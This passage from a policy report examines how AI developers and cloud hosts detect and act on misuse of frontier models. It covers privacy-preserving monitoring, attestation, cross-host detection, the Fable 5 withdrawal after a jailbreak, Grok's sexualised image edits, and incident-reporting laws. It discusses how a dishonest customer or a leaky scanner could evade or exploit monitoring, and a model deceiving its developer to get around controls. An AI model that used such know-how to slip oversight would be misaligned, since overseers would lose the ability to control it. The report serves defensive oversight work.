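| Who holds the keys | The customer, for content on OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer |
| Who may read flagged content | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
| What the developer receives | Type and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata |
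| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case with transcript identifiers |
| Who decides what to do | OpenAI, about enforcement; the customer investigates | The customer; Anthropic's own powers are unclear |
| Status in late November 2026 | Unclear | Public beta |

The entries for EFS assume that the customer uses all of EFS's protections. In September, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separate options, so a security team told that a supplier "uses EFS" should ask which ones the supplier turned on.

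### A stolen key

Suppose a criminal steals a retailer's API key and uses it at night to write ransomware. Each request may look ordinary, but the retailer's staff have never worked at 3 a.m. or asked about disabling backups.

Both designs handle this case fairly well because the customer is a victim and wants to help. Anthropic explicitly looks for stolen credentials. OpenAI does not mention them, but its software could flag the ransomware itself. In either case, the retailer gets an alert, finds requests that none of its staff made, and cancels the key.

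The main weakness is slow response. Abdullahi reports that Claude Platform customers may have to respond to a Safety Case within seven calendar days. The criminals in Anthropic's September report who switched to stolen keys attacked roughly thirty companies in about four days. It is unclear whether Anthropic would suspend a key based on its own alert before the customer replied.

A thief who also broke into the retailer's cloud account could delete the alerts before anyone read them. The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping the safety records in a separate account with different administrators.

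### A customer that is the wrongdoer

Suppose a small consulting firm passes the eligibility checks and then uses the model to hack its clients' competitors. Under either design, the firm learns from the alert that the monitor has detected the misuse.

OpenAI's description covers at least part of this case. OpenAI receives the type and severity of the activity and can act against the firm without its cooperation. But it can't check whether the alert was right, so it has to choose between cutting off a customer based only on an automated alert and waiting for an explanation from a firm that may be committing a crime. The firm could send the conversations to clear itself, but a dishonest firm could substitute harmless ones.

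The monitoring software could prevent that substitution by including a hash of each flagged transcript in its signal. If the firm later submitted a transcript, OpenAI could compute its hash and compare the two to confirm that the text was the same. OpenAI has not described such a check.

Under the arrangement Anthropic described in September, the wrongdoer would have handled this case almost entirely alone. Since the beta, Anthropic knows that an alert exists and expects the firm to respond, but the firm can say that its staff were testing their own systems. Anthropic could grow suspicious if the firm kept giving that answer, and its usage policy still applies to EFS customers. But neither the announcement nor the coverage of the beta describes what happens when Anthropic doubts a customer's explanation.

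The firm also controls the storage and the keys, so it might delete the records or block the scans. The service could guard against this by refusing new requests whenever it cannot write or scan the records. Both companies should state whether they do this, since it determines whether a dishonest customer can switch the monitoring off.

### A campaign across two customers and two hosts

In the hardest case, an attacker has two stolen keys, one from a law firm that uses Claude on Bedrock and one from a manufacturer that uses it on Google Cloud. The attacker uses the first key to study a power company's network and the second to write tools for breaking into it.

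AWS runs the safeguards for the law firm, and Google runs them for the manufacturer. If neither half of the work looks dangerous enough alone, there is no alert. If both halves do, each customer gets a Safety Case about its own transcripts, and Anthropic may get two alerts in the same category. With hundreds of alerts a week, Anthropic would have little reason to connect these two.

Anthropic says its monitoring correlates data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but neither company says whether the accounts can belong to different customers. Comparing two customers' full records would require software with access to both sets of keys at once, and customers who asked for separate keys might well refuse to allow that.

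### Software that can read the data

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), written before the beta, raises a more basic objection to both designs, which is that "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it". The developer's software has to unlock and read a conversation to scan it. An attacker could steal the stored data or a court could demand it, and neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

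The objection is correct, but ordinary use of a model already exposes the text to software, because the machines that run Claude have to process a prompt to answer it. EFS adds a second program that reads the text, and 30 days of stored records for it to read. The records probably matter more, because a thief who gets in on one day could take a month of conversations. Metz reports that OpenAI has an early test of "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its technology processes them.

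One reply to the objection relies on confidential computing. Companies usually encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt it in memory to use it. With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area of memory where the data is readable, but the computer's owner, operating system and other programs cannot read it.

The customer also needs to know which program is inside, and can check this through remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer's key system compares this hash with that of a program the customer has approved, and releases the decryption key only if they match. If the developer secretly replaced the scanner with a program that copied conversations, the hash would change and the key system would not release the decryption key.

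Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in a talk summary, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that these methods can be audited and give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. OpenAI's August post does not mention either method, so customers cannot assume that Private Safety Processing uses them.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it behaves well. An approved scanner could still leak content through its alerts, so the size of each alert matters. Suppose an alert contains one of 16 types of activity and one of 4 levels of severity, which makes 64 possible alerts, or 6 bits of information each. Even a scanner designed to leak could then send only 6,000 bits in a thousand alerts, apart from what it could encode in their timing. That is 750 bytes, or about a paragraph of text. If each alert also had a free-text summary, the limit would be far higher.

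Tetali lists updates among the open challenges. Attackers change their methods, so the scanner has to change too, and every new version has a new hash. A bank that reviews each version for a month will always run an old one. If it approves every version automatically, attestation gives it little protection. An independent auditor could approve versions for many customers at once without publishing the detection rules, which attackers would like to study. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the protected areas of processors, so these methods make spying harder but not impossible.

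### Clio and patterns without transcripts

A developer that holds the conversations can still limit what its analysts see. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose and described it in a 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues. Clio adds privacy steps to the layered review described earlier. Its summaries leave out identifying details, it discards groups from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model checks the group descriptions for private information. An analyst might see the description "requests for help with tax forms" and the size of the group, but not the forms themselves.

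To measure accuracy, the researchers generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate privacy test, the amount of private information fell at each stage until the researchers could detect none in the output. These results are encouraging, but the accuracy test measured how well Clio recovers broad topics, not how often it finds a rare, deliberately disguised attack.

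Clio did help detect coordinated abuse by revealing a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. To act on a finding like this, staff have to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Anthropic allowed a small number of authorised staff to do this for safety investigations, which meant weaker privacy protections in these higher-stakes cases. Anthropic excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements from the analysis.

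In 2025 Anthropic extended Clio with a related method for agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers can find harm spread over many small actions. Also in 2025, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google published Urania, which groups conversations much as Clio does but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output.

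Under the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so nobody can learn much about one conversation from the output. For *k* conversations the limit is e^(kε). With 100 conversations it is e^10, or about 22,000, so a large campaign can show up in the output. But the same guarantee hides a single conversation about making a poison, however dangerous it is. Differential privacy therefore suits the study of trends and large campaigns, but developers still need classifiers that check each request.

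### Sending the question to the data

Clio works on conversations that one company can analyse together, but when conversations are split between two hosts, no one company can do that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical records. A dangerous side effect may be too rare for one insurer to notice, but insurers and hospitals do not want to give their patients' records to the government.

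The FDA's Sentinel system, which Congress called for in 2007, leaves patient records with the organisations that hold them. Each participating organisation converts a copy of its data to a common format and keeps it on its own secured systems. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends every participant the same program. Each participant runs it, checks the results and returns them, usually as totals. If one insurer finds 12 cases of liver damage among 40,000 people taking a drug and another finds 15 among 50,000, the FDA can add these up to 27 cases among 90,000 people, or 3 in 10,000, without seeing any patient's file.

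Anthropic could send AWS and Google a question in the same way, such as how many accounts had used a certain prompt template against power companies in the past month. Both hosts would need records to search. They have these records for Fable's ordinary customers, but AWS would have few for most OpenAI models. If the records were in customers' own storage under EFS, the customers would also have to permit this kind of search. The hosts would need common definitions too, since "account" and "flag" do not mean the same thing on every platform.

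They would also have to prevent questions that expose a customer. If Anthropic asked how many accounts used a template and got 41, then asked again excluding one law firm and got 40, it would know that the firm had used it. A common precaution is to withhold small totals, such as those below 10. That works for drug safety, where the answer is a rate across many patients, but an attacker may have only one account on each host, which the precaution would hide. It would be better for the host's own abuse team to receive the small results, investigate them, and tell Anthropic only that it has found something.

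Totals also cannot show that two accounts are used by the same attacker. If AWS and Google each report one match, the total is two whether the matches come from two harmless users or one attacker. The hosts could compare account details with private set intersection, a method that lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Names, addresses and payment cards would not link the law firm and the manufacturer in the earlier case, because both are victims and their details differ. The hosts would have to compare details that come from the attacker, such as the server used or the way prompts are written.

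Finally, the hosts would need to answer quickly. The FDA can spend months on a question about a drug because the medical records will still exist. If a host deletes conversations after 30 days and takes three weeks to approve a search of the past 30 days, the conversations from the first 21 of those days will be gone before the search begins.

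## Acting on a signal across all channels

A match between two hosts' records protects nobody until someone closes an account, changes a safeguard or warns a victim. Usually no single person can do all of this everywhere a model runs, because different companies control different channels.

### From a flag to a closed case

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Monday morning, a classifier on a developer's API flags an agent running Heron 3.1 that is copying patient files from a dental chain's server. The account belongs to a small web-design firm, and the instructions describe the job as a data migration.

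The flag goes to an intake desk, which also takes reports from hosts, researchers, victims and the press. The analyst on duty opens the session and confirms that the copying is real. He records the model version, the register entry and the date each channel's logs expire.

He then judges severity separately for the person and the method. The person is stealing health records right now, so the account should be closed within minutes. The method might still work for anyone else on any channel after that account is closed.

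For methods that get past safeguards, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines a severity scale that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could obtain it

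The migration story would score high on the third criterion because the migration worked on the first attempt, but it would score low on the first criterion if an older model would copy the files just as readily. The published criteria do not include the number of exposed deployments, which a register could supply.

At 2:40 the analyst hands the case to the enforcement manager on call, who becomes its named owner. She can close any account on the developer's own channels without a meeting. She also has phone numbers for each host's abuse team and for the executive who can withdraw Heron 3.1 altogether.

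She disables the web firm's key before searching, because the copying is still going on. The attacker will then know that someone has noticed. In a slow espionage campaign with no immediate victim, she might have watched for a day to find the other accounts.

In the developer's own records, she finds an app account opened nine days earlier with the same instructions and network address, and closes that too. On the cloud host's platform she can only ask the host to act, so she sends it the wording of the template, the address and the hours of activity, but not the web firm's name. By 9 a.m. the host has found two matching accounts. It suspends the one that shares the attacker's address and leaves the other alone, because it belongs to a contractor who has migrated data for dentists for years. The developer might have banned both because it doesn't know the contractor's history.

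Contracts vary, but powers over each channel typically look like this:

| Channel | Who can cut off one user | Who can withdraw the version | What the developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app and direct API | Developer | Developer | Both |
| Platform where the host runs the model | Host | Host | Ask, or invoke the contract |
| Customer's product on the developer's API | Customer | Developer | Cut off the whole customer |
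| Customer's product on a host's platform | Customer | Host | Ask the host or the customer |
| Developer's staff and agents | Developer | Developer | Both |
| Evaluator using the developer's API | Evaluator or developer | Developer | Both |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, for all copies | Nothing |

By Wednesday the developer has trained a classifier to recognise the migration story. The developer can switch it on immediately for its own app and API, but the host has to install it on the copy of the model that the host runs. Some research projects may have turned classifiers off, so someone has to send the same test requests through every channel in the register before the developer can call the problem fixed.

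The dental chain needs to know which server the attacker entered, when, and which files the agent copied, but it doesn't need the prompts. The web firm needs to know that someone has stolen its key. The developer may also go to the police, and it has little reason to wait while a theft is in progress.

The web firm appeals on Monday morning because its clients' websites have stopped working. A reviewer who did not make the original decision finds that the firm had accidentally published its key, and restores the account with a new key. The owner of the app account also appeals, claiming to be a security tester, but cannot name a client. The host handles appeals from the accounts it suspended. If the developer had named the web firm to other companies as a suspect, the developer would now have to send each of them a correction.

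The owner can close the case when every register entry for Heron 3.1 has a dated result: searched, fixed, or not affected (with the reason). A second check a month later would show whether the attacker has come back under another name.

### How fast each channel dropped Fable

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a good test of whether a decision can reach every channel, because it applied everywhere at once. It began when Amazon, which hosted the models, called US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June with a report on a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself.

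An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

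The outage trackers IsDown and Pingoru copied the notices that followed. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Anthropic's notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has AWS's. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) have the notices from Notion and Netlify, which offer Claude through their own products. The times below assume that IsDown, like Pingoru, uses UTC.

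| Channel | Notice | US Eastern time | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app and API | Anthropic has suspended access | 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic has asked AWS to revoke access in all regions | 9:26 p.m. | 4 h 5 min |
| Notion | Fable is disabled; custom agents will use Opus 4.8 | 11:04 p.m. | 5 h 43 min |
| Netlify's AI Gateway | Requests to Fable are failing | 4:25 a.m. | 11 h 4 min |

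These are the times of the notices, which may differ from when access ended. Netlify's requests were already failing when it posted, so its customers may have lost the model hours earlier. Axios reported that users lost access at about 10 p.m. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across its Copilot programming assistant the same day but did not give a time. Google Cloud and Microsoft do not appear to have published a time either.

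The known channels seem to have followed within several hours, and most of the delay probably came from deciding what to do. Anthropic's executives were still talking to the administration after it told them the order was coming. A fast technical switch doesn't help much if nobody has agreed beforehand who may use it.

The slowest channel matters most when an attacker can move to it. If five channels drop a dangerous version in ten minutes and the sixth takes 11 hours, the average delay is just under two hours, but an attacker with access to the sixth can keep using that version for the full 11 hours.

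Cutting off all users also did damage. The Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee) says that new sessions in Claude's products moved to another model, but Fable sessions already in progress ended with an error. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who warned that blunt restrictions could slow the repair of security flaws and push people towards "less transparent channels". If she is right, a suspension can leave the developer less able to see how people use AI.

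Anthropic could act more narrowly with Mythos because it knew each partner. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had revoked one global telecom company's Mythos access without any threat of export controls. A register of who can reach each deployment makes such narrow action possible.

### A dispute over severity

Amazon, the government and Anthropic disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic says the method led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's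 thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic's comparison with other models strongly suggests that the capability gain was small. It is weaker evidence that Amazon was wrong to report the bypass, because a bypass that reveals something minor may lead to a worse one. The proposed scale would give both sides common terms, but an outside referee that both sides accept would help more, because under the scale alone the developer would still be scoring a flaw in its own product.

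The fix took more than two weeks to reach the public. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on its own channels on 1 July and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Bedrock the same day.

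Customers had to do some of the clean-up themselves. InfoQ advised Bedrock users who had turned on data sharing for Fable to restore the stricter setting. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells affected companies in its Mondaq version to find every indirect integration, check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. Netlify marked its incident resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable returned, so a developer shouldn't treat a partner's closed ticket as proof of the model's status.

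### Grok's limits in one place and not another

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the chatbot Grok and bought the social network X in 2025. People can use Grok by replying to its account on X, through other parts of X, or in a separate Grok app. After users made it undress people in photographs, including women and children, X restricted image editing in January 2026.

The first restriction covered only part of one channel. It stopped free users from requesting image edits in public replies to Grok, TechSpot reported. The feature still worked on X's desktop site, and users of X's mobile app could reach it by pressing on an image. The standalone Grok app did not change.

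*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced broader limits on 14 January, including blocking all users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where this is illegal. But TechSpot describes that block as applying to the Grok account and to Grok within X, which again leaves out the separate app.

Reuters then had nine reporters try dozens of prompts. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), Grok still produced sexualised images without the subjects' consent. The new safeguards may have missed some channels or worked badly where they applied. A developer can find out which by sending the same prompts through every channel and comparing the results.

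Common ownership of the channels didn't guarantee that a fix would reach all of them. The first restriction dealt with the most public form of the abuse, which also embarrassed the company most, but an image harms its victim wherever someone makes it.

### The account OpenAI banned

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI noticed the danger but acted on it only inside its own service. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and human reviewers considered both a ban and a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

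On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. After the authorities released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI reported that account to the police.

More pooling would not have changed the referral decision about the first account, because the reviewers already had the conversations and judged them below the threshold. It might have exposed the second account earlier. Whether that would have mattered depends on what she wrote there and when, which OpenAI has not made public.

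O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's criteria now allow a referral even if a user has not discussed a target, a means and a time, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of its automated thresholds.

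It is harder to tell how well OpenAI carried these out. O'Leary dated the new criteria only to "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked for the date. Solomon told BetaKit he had not seen a detailed plan (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). He later asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request was sensible because a new threshold otherwise applies only to future cases.

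British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes the suit as showing that OpenAI never delivered promised reforms, but no court has ruled on the suit's allegations.

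The clearest sign of change is that OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the figure and notes that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. A referral can send armed police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or describing an unwanted thought, and people who fear that may stop asking for help. OpenAI could publish how many referrals it later judged mistaken and how many the police acted on.

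Canada had not decided when companies must report. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

### What the law requires companies to report

Laws on frontier AI mostly require reports about the model's role in serious harm, so they would not necessarily have required a warning about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific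 deadlines for these reports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident", with four types:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
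- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
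| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
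| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Differences in what counts as reportable matter more than differences in deadlines. The theft of dental records might be reportable under the EU code as a serious cybersecurity breach. It would almost certainly not be reportable in California, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. On the published facts, Anthropic's four evaluation incidents probably fall outside SB 53 for the same reason, even though its models entered real organisations' systems. A developer that tracked only incidents reportable in California would probably have recorded none of these.

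SB 53 covers internal use. Large developers must include it in their published safety frameworks. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The EU AI Act is less clear. Its duties generally depend on a company placing a model on the market, although one recital says the most powerful models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A model that a company uses for research and never releases could fall outside the act.

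### When a company knows

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, and the EU code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Neither defines which employee's knowledge counts.

Suppose a customer-support agent learns on 1 March that a patient died after someone attacked a hospital's computers. On 4 March a researcher finds that Heron wrote the attack code, but she doesn't know about the death. An analyst connects the two facts on 20 March. If the company became aware on 4 March, when its staff collectively had both facts, the EU code's ten-day deadline is 14 March, before anyone realised there was a deadline. If it became aware only on 20 March, the deadline is 30 March.

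US courts often treat what an employee learns at work as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been more cautious, especially when a case depends on intent. No court appears to have applied this approach to an AI incident law.

The later date rewards companies whose units communicate poorly, since the delay postpones their deadlines. The earlier date can punish a company for missing a connection that nobody could reasonably have made. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 took a middle course and started the reporting period when a developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A careful developer would record when any unit first received each fact and report as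 soon as someone reasonably suspected a link, since it can correct the report later.

Hosts have fewer duties under these laws. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so hosting Claude does not by itself require AWS to report an incident involving it. The EU rules for general-purpose models also fall mainly on the developer, though a company that modifies a model substantially can become a provider itself. Signatories to the EU code must make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents to them, but the code does not require those companies to report. Once the EU act's rules for high-risk systems apply, businesses that use such systems will have to tell the provider about serious incidents.

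In the EU, other laws can still apply to a host. Cloud companies must report significant incidents affecting their own services under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and data-protection law requires a processor to tell its customer about a personal data breach without undue delay. Neither rule helps much if a criminal uses a working cloud service to attack someone else. The developer therefore needs a contract specifying what the host must report, to whom and within how many hours.

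### Warning other companies

An attacker banned by one developer can move to another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A forum is a good place to share warnings about attack methods, since every member may need them. Urgent reports about a particular account are better sent directly to the one company that can act on them.

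A useful direct notice might include the time, the type of harm, the attacker's server address, a hash or short description of the prompt template, and a person to call. The sender should also say how certain they are and what reply they expect. In the dental case, this information was enough for the host to find the second account without receiving anyone's conversation.

Governments can also be a channel for warnings. Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that a planned US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities would probably sort jailbreak reports too, but that people questioned whether the government still had enough skilled staff. After June, some companies may hesitate to report a flaw to an agency that might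 withdraw their product or a rival's.

Competition law limits what rivals may discuss. They can usually share technical facts about an attack, but not prices, release plans or customer lists. An agreement among them to refuse a certain customer could be an illegal boycott, so each company should decide for itself based on the evidence. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some antitrust protection for exchanging cyber threat information. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025, so a company relying on it has to check that it is in force.

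The privacy objection is stronger when the notice names a person. A mistaken ban by one developer is a nuisance, but a mistaken warning sent to five developers could shut someone out of every leading model, with no company clearly responsible for hearing the appeal. Companies should share information about methods and infrastructure by default, and personal details only for grave threats. They should also record who received each warning so that they can tell every recipient if an appeal succeeds.

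### Checks from outside

A developer may honestly believe that its procedure covers every channel and be wrong, as Anthropic was about its contractors' chats. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could check coverage in ways that a reader of published reports cannot. With access to serving logs, the evaluator could look for running deployments missing from the register. With access to the case system, they could pick ten closed cases and ask for proof that the fix reached each channel. They could also use a method from internal auditing and plant harmless test signals on the app, the API, a research project and an evaluator's account.

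A company that loses 10% of signals still has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of handling all 30 test signals correctly. Thirty consecutive successes are therefore good evidence that the loss rate is below 10%, but ruling out a 1% loss rate with the same confidence would take about 300 consecutive successes. The test signals should also vary, because staff who learn to recognise one kind will handle it unusually well.

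An evaluator inside Anthropic still could not read Bedrock's conversations, and could check AWS's response only if AWS agreed. Customer-held keys create a similar limit. The developer could at least let the evaluator see each request it sent to a host and when the host replied, which would show whether hosts cooperate in practice.

The other difficulty is keeping the evaluator independent, because someone who depends on the company for a desk, a login and permission to publish may grow reluctant to embarrass it. The terms should let the evaluator choose what to inspect, report serious gaps to the board and a regulator, and publish findings with redactions only for security or privacy. The company should also have to say so publicly if it ends the arrangement early.

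Some of this work has begun, though not all of it under the September pledge. METR has finished its study of Anthropic's research and agreed to investigate the four evaluation incidents, but each project is limited to a fixed subject. Neither developer appears to have published results from a standing evaluator who can check every channel, or a coverage figure that an outsider has confirmed.
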